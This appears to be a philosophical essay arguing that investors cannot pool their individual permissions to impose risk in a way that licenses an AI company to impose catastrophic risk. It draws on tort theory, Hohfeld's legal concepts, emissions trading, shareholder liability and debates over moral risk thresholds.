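A defender of the pooling argument also can't infer that two people were permitted to impose a risk on each other from the fact that neither owes the other compensation for it. If two men race each other down a public road at 100 miles an hour and collide, perhaps neither should recover damages from the other, since they endangered each other equally, but the police may still arrest both of them.

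Fletcher allows useful non-reciprocal activities on the condition that either the injurer or the public compensates the victims. A cement company can compensate a neighbor whose garden its plant covers in dust. Nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so his reasons for tolerating the plant don't seem to extend to the risk of such a catastrophe.

### Which unit to compare

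Drivers impose reciprocal risks on each other, but Fletcher also lists motoring, along with oil spills, air pollution and sonic booms, among the useful activities that impose non-reciprocal risks on the people around them.

Fletcher's example is *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), in which the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders injured by a defective car to recover from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Manufacturers pass such costs on, so the practical question was whether everyone who buys a car should pay a bit more to compensate people on the sidewalk. Fletcher thought the reason for making them pay was that motoring as a whole exposes pedestrians to a danger they don't impose in return. He admitted that the court had grouped pedestrians with other drivers, but thought its opinion focused more on who endangers whom than on whether motoring is useful.

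Fletcher's claims are consistent because he treats the risk between one driver and another as reciprocal, but not the risk between drivers as a group and pedestrians as a group. This still creates a problem for the careful driver in the pooling argument, because many of the people along her road are on foot. If they never drive, her risk to them isn't reciprocal, and Fletcher's theory seems to entitle them to compensation when she hits them, even if she was driving perfectly. Any permission she has to endanger them must therefore come from something other than reciprocity.

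The choice of unit matters even more when people combine. Suppose everyone in a village flies a hobby drone over everyone else's garden, so the risks are reciprocal. Then half the villagers sell their drones and pool the money to buy a helicopter, which their club flies over the whole village. Each member's drone had imposed only the kind of risk that his neighbors imposed on him, but the helicopter imposes a risk on neighbors outside the club that they don't impose in return. Fletcher's test compares the risk that caused the injury with the risk that the victim imposed in return, so if the helicopter injures one of these neighbors, the relevant risk is the helicopter's.

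### Minorities and kinds of risk

One of the two objections Fletcher raised to his own theory concerns minorities. It is unclear whether everyone must take up crop dusting before it becomes a reciprocal risk, or whether half the community is enough. He considered treating a risk as non-reciprocal towards anyone who doesn't take part in the activity. That would protect the man who refuses to own a plane, but it would also make the risk from a dog non-reciprocal towards someone who keeps only a cat, and Fletcher wanted the risks from dogs and cats to cancel out.

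That leads to Fletcher's other worry, how to tell when two risks are of the same kind. A dog and a cat seem close enough, but a car and a bicycle are a less clear case, as are a street baseball game and a quail hunt in the woods nearby. One could argue that baseballs, arrows and bullets all create the same risk, since all are flying objects. Fletcher conceded that there is no formula for choosing the right level of description, so people have to rely on metaphors and images. He thought lawyers were too quick to assume that this is less rational than calculating costs and benefits.

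He has a point about the calculations, which leave out any consequence that nobody foresaw. But because he tolerates metaphor, his theory is weakest for new technologies, where people have not yet settled on which metaphors to use.

### Hurd's charge of incoherence

In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, published in an issue honoring Fletcher, Hurd (2003) argued that almost everything in his article was wrong, though she also called it her favorite piece of legal scholarship.

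Hurd argues that Fletcher should want people to pay for the risks they impose, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A man who keeps an ocelot next door to a family with goldfish enjoys his pet while making the family less secure. If that is unjust, it is unjust from the day he brings the animal home, and in a sense the unfair advantage ends when the ocelot gets out and mauls a child. Making people pay for risks would require an enormous insurance scheme. To find out what the owner of a pit bull owed his neighbor, officials would have to know about the risks from the neighbor's pond, his tractor and his children's boomerang.

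A defender of Fletcher could reply that an injured child has medical bills and a frightened family doesn't, which is a good reason to wait for an injury before ordering payment, even if the unfairness began earlier. This reply makes Fletcher's theory less tidy. But if Hurd is right that the unfairness is in the risk itself, Fletcher's idea is more relevant to the pooling argument than he made it, because whether a company may impose a risk should be settled before anyone knows the outcome.

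The charge of incoherence is more serious. Comparing two people's risks requires knowing how large they are, but Hurd denies that risks have an objective size. If physics is deterministic, a bullet that misses was always going to miss, and its chance of hitting was zero. On her view, probabilities only summarize what somebody has reason to believe, so the size of a risk depends on whose reasons count. The defendant and the victim know different things, and God, who knows everything, would see no risks at all. Hurd doubts that it could be fair to judge someone by the evidence of an ideal observer who is none of these three.

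Even statistics depend on how one classifies the danger. Suppose a man keeps an ocelot and his neighbor hangs heavy safes over the sidewalk. Ocelots tend to pounce from high places, so both could be classed as "risks from above", but so could airplanes, pigeons and golf balls. Descriptions can range from so specific that no two risks are alike to so general that all risks are, and Hurd sees no principled place to stop in between.

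The argument from determinism seems to prove too much, because it would count equally against insurance premiums, speed limits and the cost-benefit analysis that Fletcher was attacking. All of these use probabilities without assuming that anyone knows what will happen. Someone who shoots at a stranger and misses can't defend himself by saying that the bullet was always going to miss.

The problem of classification is harder, though sorting risks by injury rather than mechanism avoids some of it. The right to equal security is a right to security from harm, so we should ask how likely each neighbor is to kill or maim the other, and it doesn't much matter whether the danger comes from above. But the estimate will still depend on whether we use the record of ocelots, of pets in general or of this particular ocelot. The answers are close together for cars, where the classes are large and familiar,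 but they may not be for something without a record.

However, a defender of pooling can't use Hurd's argument to dismiss Fletcher's limits, because pooling also needs a common unit of risk. The risks people may impose can't be added together if nobody can say whether a dog is as dangerous as a barbecue.

Hurd's last objection is that an unknown risk that never turns into harm is not bad for anyone. If a man walks under the safe without noticing it and it doesn't fall, his life goes no worse. In her terms, the person who hung it there may be *culpable*, but he has not *wronged* the man below. The sleeping stranger in Smith's revolver case makes this hard to accept. But Hurd is using "wrong" in a technical sense. She doesn't say that reckless people who never hurt anybody are free to go on being reckless, and she allows that the state may punish them.

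### Avoidability and benefit

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, looked for a moral reason why non-reciprocity should matter, considering fairness, standing and causation, and found none compelling. He argued that two other considerations override non-reciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

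Suppose a pilot volunteers to spray a river to kill mosquitoes that carry malaria, and everyone in the village is healthier as a result. If some of the spray harms a villager, the risk was certainly non-reciprocal, since she did nothing to endanger the pilot. But it isn't obvious that he should have to pay her out of his own pocket, whereas it would be obvious if he had been spraying his own cotton for profit.

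Fletcher could accommodate some of this. He already excuses people who couldn't have known about a danger or escaped it, and he counts carelessness as exceeding the normal level of risk, so his theory partly covers avoidability. He refuses to consider benefits because he doesn't want judges to sacrifice one person to the general welfare. But whether the pilot or the villager benefits is a question about the two of them, and he thought judges should look at the two parties. So he could perhaps have considered who benefits without adopting the paradigm of reasonableness.

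In later work Slavny combined the two considerations into one ground for a duty to compensate, which falls on the party who mainly benefits from the harmful conduct and could have avoided the harm with the least burden. This would be no more favorable to investors than Fletcher's rule. They fund the company for profit, and a stranger without shares can do little to avoid what the company does with their money.

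### Keating and the enterprise

In both of Fletcher's paradigms, one person has usually injured another. Gregory Keating thinks this picture is out of date. He starts from an 1897 lecture in which Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that tort law came from a time of isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, whereas the courts were now busy with accidents from railroads and factories. A railroad that runs for long enough will kill people, and its operators can be sure of this in a way that someone who swings a stick too wildly in a crowd can't be sure of injuring anyone.

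Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends the rule that a business should pay for the accidents characteristic of its activities, whether or not anyone was careless. Economists supported the rule because it deters accidents and spreads their cost. Fletcher thought that spreading the cost had no place in a fair system of torts, since it would make people pay because they are rich or well insured, for example, rather than because of what they have done. Keating agrees that people should pay only for what they have done, but he argues that an enterprise has imposed risks for its own advantage, and that those who share the benefits should share the costs.

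This is a kind of pooling in which the members of the enterprise share the cost of damages. An unlucky stranger shouldn't bear a crushing loss when a million people who profit from the business could each bear a tiny part of it. It doesn't follow that the business may create more danger because more people can split the damages.

Keating (2025) answers four critics of his book *Reasonableness and Risk*, in which he developed these ideas, in a paper of the same title. He argues that reciprocity requires people to impose *equal* risks on each other, and that equal risks can be large or small. Careful drivers endanger each other equally whether the speed limit is 55 miles an hour or 100, but more of them die when it is 100.

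He illustrates this with *Losee v. Buchanan*, an 1873 New York case about a steam boiler that exploded. The English judges in *Rylands* had restored the balance between the parties by making the landowner pay for the damage. The New York court held the boiler's owner liable only if he had been negligent, partly because his neighbors were free to impose equal risks on him. Both rules satisfy reciprocity, but the English rule tends to keep the general level of danger down, while the New York rule encourages everybody to raise it. Choosing between them requires asking whether the risks are worth running, and Keating thinks physical safety has special weight in the answer because people can't lead lives of their own without it.

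If Keating is right, reciprocity implies only that everyone should have the same allowance. It can't determine the value of *r*, each investor's allowance in the pooling argument.

One of the critics, Diego Papayannis, objected that Keating had turned strict liability into a price list, on which anyone may harm his neighbors if he pays. Keating disagreed, replying that paying for the damage is what stops it from being a wrong. The captain in *Vincent* was justified in saving his ship by damaging the dock, but the shipowner would not have been justified in doing so without paying for the damage. Similarly, in *Boomer*, existing New York law called for closing the plant, and the court changed the law because the company was already taking every available precaution and damages would do less harm than closure. Keating also admits that payment has limits. A dock can be made as good as new, but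 if blasting kills someone, money can only support the family and stop the company from profiting by the death.

Stone (2025), in *Gregory Keating's Framework for Understanding Tort Law*, objects that Keating, like the economists, begins with something valuable in itself, in his case people's ability to act effectively, and then uses the law to promote it. This makes it hard to explain why a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger, since the stranger is about to lose all ability to act. Stone thinks tort law is about what one person does to another, which is closer to Fletcher's picture of two parties in a courtroom. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, accepts some of Keating's claims but has reservations about others, including his case for strict liability.

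The rescue objection is a good objection to a complete theory of torts. It is weaker against Keating's claim about enterprises, because a railroad that runs over a stranger is not in the position of a passer-by.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Something like Fletcher's distinction survives in the American rules on abnormally dangerous activities. Anyone who carries on such an activity is liable for the harm it does even if he "has exercised the utmost care", as the second Restatement of Torts puts it. The second Restatement gave judges a list of factors to weigh in deciding whether an activity was abnormally dangerous, including how common it was and its value to the community. The third dropped value to the community as a factor and reduced the test to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care,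 and it must not be "one of common usage".

Dropping the activity's value from the test brought it closer to Fletcher's view that judges should consider the risk and not its social benefits. He also thought common usage mattered because few people take part in an uncommon activity, so those it endangers are unlikely to be endangering others in the same way. Blasting fails the test of common usage and driving passes it, although driving kills many more people.

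But common usage isn't quite the same as reciprocity. The official comments on the third Restatement discuss a company that sends electricity through wires. Only one company may do this in a given town, and its customers don't impose a similar risk on it. The comments still treat this as common usage, because the wires are everywhere and run into nearly every home.

The number of shareholders doesn't affect whether an activity is common. Blasting would not become a common activity if a quarry sold stock to a million people, since they would own the quarry without blasting anything. The electric company's activity would be just as common if one person owned all the shares.

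## Whether one person's permission can be used by another

Even if an investor's permission to impose ordinary risk is a definite amount, like a bank balance, he still needs a way to transfer it to the company. Goodpaster's principle that nobody can give what he lacks doesn't rule this out, because the investor has the permission. But people can't give away some things they have, such as a driver's license. The second premise of the pooling argument, that each person may have an agent use his permission for him, therefore needs its own defense.

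### Fried's risk pool

Charles Fried's *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) proposes a risk pool, which is the closest thing in the literature to a stock of permitted risk. People contribute to the pool by living and dealing with one another, and they may draw on it, by putting others at risk, when their ends are serious enough. A woman may put pedestrians at some risk to get to the dentist, and an ambulance driver may put them at more risk to reach someone having a heart attack.

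Fried lets risks at different times offset each other, so people don't have to impose risks and bear them on the same day. A retired man who drove for forty years and now walks everywhere can't complain that today's drivers endanger him while he endangers nobody.

Transferring permission seems to help the investors' case. If ten friends stock a wine cellar together and one goes abroad, he can let another drink his share. Perhaps an investor who always takes the train could likewise let a company impose the risk he was permitted to impose by driving but never did.

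But the friends can do this only because each of them owns a tenth of the bottles, and a risk pool can work without individual shares. Fletcher mentions an ambulance that injures a pedestrian while speeding to rescue another, and asks whether to consider only the injured pedestrian's interests or those of pedestrians in general, who may one day need an ambulance themselves. The case can also be used to test whether people draw on each other's shares. If the ambulance driver was allowed to go that fast, it was because someone's life depended on it, not because the patient had transferred to him the driving he would miss while in the hospital. The ambulance could go just as fast for a notorious speeder who had long ago used up any reasonable share.

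A defender of pooling could say that curing diseases with AI is also a serious end. Perhaps it is, but then the company may draw on the pool in its own right, no matter who owns the company. If the end isn't serious enough, adding investors, most of whom are saving for retirement, doesn't make it more serious.

### Liberties, claims and powers

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld thought that lawyers confused themselves by using the word "right" for several different things. He distinguished these by what each implied about somebody else.

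| What one person has | What it means | What the other person has |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other person must do something, or must not do it | Duty |
| Liberty | The first person has no duty to the other to refrain | No claim that the first person refrain |
| Power | The first person can choose to change the other's legal position | Liability to the change |
| Immunity | The other person cannot change the first person's legal position | Disability |

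A permission, in the sense of the absence of a duty, is a liberty, which Hohfeld preferred to call a "privilege". A landowner has a claim that his neighbor stay off the land and a liberty to walk on it himself. People easily confuse claims with liberties. Hohfeld quotes an English judge, Mr. Justice Cave, who complained that lawyers had spoken of a man's perfect right to fire a gun. They meant only that he was free to fire it as long as he infringed nobody's rights.

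Hohfeld uses a shrimp salad to show that someone can have a liberty to do something without having a claim that others let him do it. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. If he eats it, he violates nobody's rights. If one of the owners holds on to the dish so tightly that he can't eat it, the owner doesn't violate his rights either.

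The man who has the owners' permission to eat the salad also can't give anyone else permission to eat it. Hohfeld doesn't say so, but it follows from why the man himself may eat it. The owners waived their claim that he leave the salad alone, but they still have the same claim against everyone else. If he invites a friend to finish the salad, the friend needs the owners' permission too.

The man with the salad has a liberty, but he would need a power to license the friend. If A writes to B offering to sell him some land for $10,000, B has the power to bind A to the sale by mailing an acceptance. A person can have a power without the liberty to use it. For example, a landowner who has promised one neighbor not to sell to another can still sell to the second neighbor, but doing so breaks his promise.

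A driver is much like the man with the salad. She is free to put pedestrians at ordinary risk, but they have claims against greater risks. A pedestrian can waive his own claim, as a stuntman does when he lets a colleague drive straight at him. Neither the driver nor someone who has merely invested in her taxi business can waive it for him. In Hohfeld's terms, the investor has a disability and the pedestrian has an immunity.

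This limit still leaves room for agency. Hohfeld explains that when someone appoints an agent, she grants him powers, such as the power to sell her property, make contracts that bind her, or discharge a debt that somebody owes her. In each case the agent changes the principal's own legal position, with her agreement. She can't give him the power to waive a stranger's claims, because she doesn't have that power herself.

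Hohfeld thought the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se* ("he who acts through another acts himself") tended to obscure how agency works. The maxim justifies blaming a man who hires an arsonist, but it doesn't mean the arsonist may burn anything.

Some people have powers over others who never agreed to them. A sheriff with a writ of execution, a court order to collect a debt, can sell the debtor's property. But this power comes from a court, and the sheriff's neighbors couldn't give it to him even if they all signed a petition.

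Hohfeld's distinctions don't seem to depend on courts, though he was writing about law and moral permissions might be looser. Sichelman's (2021) annotated edition, *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, largely endorses them and reads them more formally than earlier commentators did. Outside the law, too, the person with the claim decides how far a permission extends. If a woman tells her brother, "Use the house, and let in anyone you need," he may let a plumber in.

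Premise 2 would be true if pedestrians had given drivers a permission that broad, but they haven't, and it is hard to see why they would. Every careful driver already has a liberty to impose ordinary risk. Receiving another person's liberty would let her do something new only if two liberties allowed her to impose more risk than one, and pedestrians have an obvious reason not to agree to that.

### The chauffeur

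People hire others to do risky things for them. A passenger who hires a chauffeur pays him to drive and decides where he goes, and he puts pedestrians at risk along the way. He may seem to be using her permission to impose that risk.

A chauffeur drives under his own permission, not his passenger's. If she is blind, or a court has banned her from driving for life, she has no permission to lend him, yet he may still drive her wherever she likes. If she has a spotless record and he is drunk, he may not drive, even though she may and has asked him to. Her request gives him a reason to make the trip but doesn't affect whether he may drive.

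Having a hundred passengers does seem to affect how much risk a bus driver may impose, though it doesn't entitle him to drive a hundred times as dangerously as a man alone in a car. A bus can do more damage than a car, and many people would object if someone drove an empty one around town all day for fun. McCarthy's view would explain this, because it allows people to impose larger risks to achieve more good, and taking a hundred people to work does more good than taking one. But on that explanation, the passengers matter because they need to get somewhere. If another hundred people bought tickets and stayed at home, the driver would be acting on behalf of twice as many customers, but he still wouldn't be entitled to drive any faster.

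A better objection is that chauffeurs drive much more than most people. A chauffeur who drives 60,000 miles a year may put pedestrians at several times the risk that an ordinary motorist does. Perhaps he is permitted to do this only because he is using his passengers' allowances as well as his own.

But nobody thinks a chauffeur without passengers would have to stop at 12,000 miles. A man who loves driving may spend every day on the road if he is careful and awake. A chauffeur would need his passengers' allowances only if each person had a ration of miles, and the rules of the rationing scheme would then determine whether he could use them.

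### Tradable permits

Governments have created rations of this kind for pollution. Huber, in *The Market for Risk*, complained that the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, let a polluter trade its duties to reduce emissions only with itself, so a company that had built an unusually clean plant couldn't use it to relieve another company of part of its duty. Huber saw little sense in this, since air quality doesn't depend on who emits the smoke.

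In 1990 Congress created allowances for power plants to emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions, and its owner could sell it or save it for a later year. A company could buy allowances from fifty others and use them all itself.

Sulfur allowances are the best counterexample for a defender of pooling. They permit companies to do something that harms strangers, yet one company can use another's allowances, add them to its own, and save them for later.

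Congress designed them to work like this. Lawmakers can also create permissions and exemptions that stay with one holder. Hohfeld quotes two US Supreme Court opinions about companies that legislatures had exempted from taxes. In *Morgan v. Louisiana*, a railroad's creditors foreclosed on it, and the Court held that the buyer did not get the railroad's exemption. Justice Field said that the exemption was for the benefit of the original company alone, and compared it to laws that protect some of a debtor's belongings from his creditors. In *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee*, however, the Court thought that a legislature had given one company another's exemption by granting it the other's "rights, privileges, and immunities".

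Congress also set a permanent cap of about 8.95 million tons a year on the power plants' allowances, so that a sale would move emissions from one place to another without raising the limit. Under the statute, an allowance is a limited authorization rather than a property right, and the government can cancel it. A plant with plenty of allowances must still obey the other limits on air pollution.

Pooling permissions involves nothing like the cap in emissions trading, under which a company that sells an allowance has one fewer to use. Hohfeld likewise describes a transfer as extinguishing one's own interest in something and creating a corresponding interest in somebody else. But a man who buys shares in an AI company still drives to work. If he has transferred his permission to the company, he should stop driving. If he hasn't, he is trying to authorize the company to impose a new risk on top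 of the one he imposes himself, and for that he would need a power over other people's claims.

A market in permissions can be unfair to some people even if it has a cap. If the power plants near one town buy allowances instead of installing filters, the total stays the same, but the town gets more of the pollution. This matters most for a poison that settles close to its source.

In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that would have allowed coal-fired power plants to trade allowances for mercury emissions. Mercury builds up in fish and can damage the brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. Opponents objected that trading would leave "hot spots" of mercury around the plants that bought allowances. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2008 on other grounds. It held in *New Jersey v. EPA* that the agency had unlawfully removed power plants from a list of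 polluters subject to stricter regulation, without first making the findings that Congress required.

The decision is therefore not much evidence for or against trading. But the complaint about hot spots is a good one, because a family living next to the buyer's chimney benefits little from cleaner air around the seller's, which may be a thousand miles away. Huber's point about chimneys is more convincing for pollution that spreads evenly.

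Who would have the authority to set up a similar market for risks in general? Joshua Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, discusses a closely related problem in his critique of Nozick, who treated each risky act as something one person does to another. Rabinowitz objected that most people both create risks and bear them, often from several people at once. He thought that a society needs enforceable public rules about who is entitled to do which risky things, and that people should judge the rules by how close they come to a particular result, such as a certain level of safety.

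It would be strange if anyone could publish such rules and enforce them on the neighbors, so Rabinowitz argued that there must also be principles, presumably democratic ones, for choosing who may do so. His argument was about the state, but it applies to a company's shareholders too. If he is right, shareholders could get transferable permissions to impose risk only under rules made by someone with public authority. Perhaps no legislature could rightly issue permissions that covered the risk of a catastrophe, but even if one could, shareholders couldn't issue them to themselves.

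### Care, insurance and answering for harm

A driver's permission comes with conditions. She has to drive carefully, and nearly every American state requires her to carry liability insurance. If she carelessly injures someone, she has to pay for any harm her insurance doesn't cover. Even if an investor could pass this permission on to a company, the same conditions would apply. Similarly, a tenant who sublets his apartment can't exempt the new tenant from the landlord's rule against pets.

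Investors can't take care on the company's behalf, since most of them don't know what its engineers do from day to day. The engineers have to take care themselves, and it isn't obvious that a driver's standard of care would be high enough. Keating notes in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* that even good drivers make frequent errors. People can live with this because most of those errors hurt nobody. The same error rate would be alarming in a laboratory handling a lethal virus.

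Keating also distinguishes how much someone is to blame from what he owes. He uses an example from Jeremy Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), in which two drivers, Fate and Fortune, are equally careless. Fate harms someone and must pay compensation that ruins him, while Fortune harms no one and owes nothing. They may deserve the same blame, but only Fate has a victim to compensate. Anyone who drives takes the risk of becoming liable as Fate did.

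Shareholders don't take that chance, because they have *limited liability*. A shareholder can lose what he paid for his shares, but he normally owes nothing more if the company can't pay for the harm it does. For example, if someone bought ten Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and the company then did so much damage that it went bankrupt, he would lose $830 but keep his house.

The company still has to pay damages, and a defender of pooling could say that this is enough. For most accidents it is more than enough, since an injured person would much rather sue a trillion-dollar company than a motorist with the minimum insurance. But if the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, the victims bear the rest.

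The American law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders pay the damages their company cannot. They were mainly concerned with incentives. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or demand a guarantee, but a stranger whom the company injures has no chance to bargain beforehand. Limited liability therefore makes dangerous businesses look more profitable than they are, because shareholders keep the gains while strangers bear some of the losses.

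Under their proposal, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to his shares, however rich he was and whether or not the others paid. Judging by its value at the offer price, Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares outstanding. If it owed its victims $1 trillion more than it could pay, shareholders would owe about $75 per share, and the man with ten shares would owe about $750 on top of the $830 he had lost.

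Other law professors doubted that this would work. In *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992), Janet Cooper Alexander argued that state courts would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders who lived elsewhere and whose only connection to the state was owning part of a company that did business there. Joseph Grundfest, in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), argued that investors would get around the rule. Shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom the courts couldn't reach or who had little to lose, while other investors would find other ways to profit from the same companies.

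Some evidence suggests that a rule of this kind need not end shareholding. California made shareholders liable for their proportion of a company's debts until 1931, and companies there still found investors. But investors then could not sell shares to an overseas fund in seconds, so Grundfest may still be right about today's markets.

Both replies concern how to collect the money, not whether shareholders ought to owe it. A man who moves abroad to escape his creditors still owes them. If the driver's permission depends on his answering for the harm he causes, an investor who has arranged never to answer for more than his stake doesn't meet that condition, even if making him answer for more would be impractical.

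Unlimited liability would put investors in a position more like the driver's, at least for harms that leave some victims alive to sue, but it still wouldn't let the company use their permissions. A rich man who promises to pay for every accident his chauffeur causes has met one of the conditions on driving, but the chauffeur still isn't allowed to drive drunk.

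## Whether separate permissions add up to a joint one

Suppose each investor could give his permission to the company after all. The company would then have millions of small permissions. Premise 3 of the pooling argument is that these add up to one large permission.

Suppose a village of a thousand people has a lake with a thousand fish in it, and each villager may take one. If they all took one on the same day, the lake would never have fish again, and hardly anyone thinks the villagers may do that. So the fact that each person may do something doesn't entail that they may all do it together.

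A defender of pooling could reply that this states the rule badly, and that a villager may take a fish only while enough remain to breed. If 300 fish must remain, the first 700 villagers may take one each and the rest may not. But then nobody has a fixed entitlement to a fish, because what each villager may do depends on how many others have already taken one. A fisherman who collected permissions from all thousand villagers could still take only 700 fish.

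Some permissions do seem to combine. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, proposes that if someone may do A whether or not she does B, and may do B whether or not she does A, then she may do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". It excludes cases where the permission to do one act depends on not doing the other. In his example, Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. She may cut either wire only if she leaves the other alone, so the principle doesn't imply that she may cut both.

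A defender of pooling should want a principle like this one, extended from one person's acts to many people's. That principle may be false for risks, though the examples of the fish and the wires don't count against it.

### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) criticizes theories on which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. (Michael Smith is not the Smith of the revolver cases.) People are hardly ever certain whether someone is innocent, so these theories need a rule for acting on probabilities. If any chance of innocence ruled out punishment, no court could convict anybody, as Huemer points out, but if only certainty ruled it out, the prohibition would almost never apply. The obvious compromise is to set a threshold. Killing someone is wrong if the chance that he is innocent exceeds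 the threshold, but below it, killing him may be right if enough good comes of it.

Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A man with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. According to his moral theory, he ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but he must never shoot one who has no idea what he is about to do. He can't tell which kind they are. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The man may shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

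1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

or nearly 8 percent, so it seems he may not shoot both. With a hundred such skiers, he would be about 98 percent likely to kill an innocent person.

This is worse for pooling than Susan's bomb, because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent. It is also a problem for the threshold view specifically, the view on which the pooling argument seemed most likely to succeed.

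### Whose risk counts, and whose acts

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups. If so, the threshold applies to each skier separately. Each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, and shooting one does not make the other any worse off, so the man with the rifle may shoot both.

This is a good reply, and it means that a large total risk can be permissible as long as each part is small. But it depends on each skier bearing only one of the risks. If two independent acts each gave the same skier a 4 percent chance of wrongful death, he would face a risk of nearly 8 percent, and the problem would return, as Huemer notes. An AI catastrophe would kill the same people whichever investor had funded it. If each person may object to the whole risk that the company imposes on him, dividing that risk among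 investors doesn't weaken his objection.

A defender might answer that the whole risk could still be below each person's threshold, and that on an individualist view it doesn't matter how many people face it. An example from Huemer makes this hard to accept. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and a soldier in a just war has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, who are either all civilians (a 10 percent chance) or all enemy fighters. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the soldier has to consider only the risk to each individual, he may bomb the building or destroy the city, but he may not shoot the man.

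A company that took a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would pass the same test if its product were expected to do enough good. That seems a reason to reject the test. Even if we accept it, the result doesn't depend on whether the company has one investor or ten million.

According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) also defends a threshold against Jackson and Smith. If Hawley is right that the threshold survives, whose acts count toward it still matters to pooling. One option is to apply the threshold to whole series of acts, so that the man may shoot either skier but not both, because shooting one uses up most of the risk he may take.

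Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. If everybody's acts count toward the total, courts would have to demand stronger evidence with every conviction, until they couldn't convict anyone. If only a person's own acts count, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A new jury might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need to be 99 percent sure.

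Pooling permissions fails whether everyone's acts count toward the risk threshold or only the agent's own. If everyone's acts count, an investor's permission shrinks as other people use theirs, as in the fish example. If only the agent's own acts count, the company is the agent, and all the risk it imposes counts toward one threshold, no matter how many people it acts for.

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. A 4 percent chance of killing an innocent person then counts against shooting 4 percent as much as the certainty of killing one would, and enough good can outweigh it. This removes the paradox because there is no threshold to cross. Risks still add up on this view, but they add to the case against acting, as they do on McCarthy's sliding scale.

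### The master button

Jackson and Smith also supposed that the man was a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange if he were permitted to kill them both with two bullets but not with one.

Tarsney suggests that people who believe in absolute prohibitions should judge each choice separately. The man faces two choices however many bullets he fires, because he could have shot either skier and spared the other. But if his only options were to shoot both or neither, he would face a single choice, and shooting would be wrong because it would carry a nearly 8 percent chance of killing an innocent person. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, since the same shot can be right or wrong depending on whether the man could have fired a different one.

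If Tarsney is right, that weakens the pooling argument. The company can't take one investor's part of the risk and decline another's. It either builds the system or doesn't, so it faces one choice, and the whole risk counts toward that choice.

However, Tarsney also describes a chain of cases, offered as an argument against absolute prohibitions, that a defender of pooling could use. Suppose that someone may take a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then surely a thousand people in different places may each do this once, each for a different group of ten. If they may, it is hard to see why one person should not be allowed to do it a thousand times in her life, unless there is a lifetime limit on the moral risk each person may take. If she may do it a thousand times, she may do it a thousand times at once, say by pressing a thousand buttons. It should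 not matter if she instead presses one master button with the same effect as all the others together, or even if the master button is the only one there is.

By this point, one person is permitted to do something that is 99.996 percent likely to kill at least one innocent person. The defender can compare the investors to the thousand people at the start of the chain, and the company to the person with the master button. Anyone who rejects pooling has to explain where the argument fails.

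Tarsney thinks the least implausible place for an absolutist to stop is the last step, at which the separate choices disappear. But even someone who accepts the whole chain needn't accept pooling. It starts with a thousand acts, each of which one person could do alone and each of which saves ten people. Pressing the master button saves ten thousand people and can be expected to kill about ten. If it is permissible, it is because of what those thousand acts would accomplish. Had the thousand people merely signed over their permissions and had nobody in need of saving, there would have been no justification for pressing any button, large or small. An investor's position is different from the beginning, because there is no small dangerous act that he could have done by himself and asked the company to do for him. (The thousand risks in the chain are also independent, while an AI catastrophe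 would kill everyone together.)

### Contributions too small to notice

Each button at the start of Tarsney's chain can kill somebody, but a single investor's contribution may be so small that it seems to affect no one.

Derek Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

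Parfit thought that each torturer still acts wrongly, because he knows that his act is one of a set that together cause great suffering. If Parfit is right, the torturers have no permissions to add up. But even if a man who makes no noticeable difference to anybody does nothing wrong, it would still be wrong to inflict the whole amount of pain. If the prison replaced the thousand torturers with one man and a master button, he couldn't defend himself by saying that each of them had been permitted to turn a switch once.

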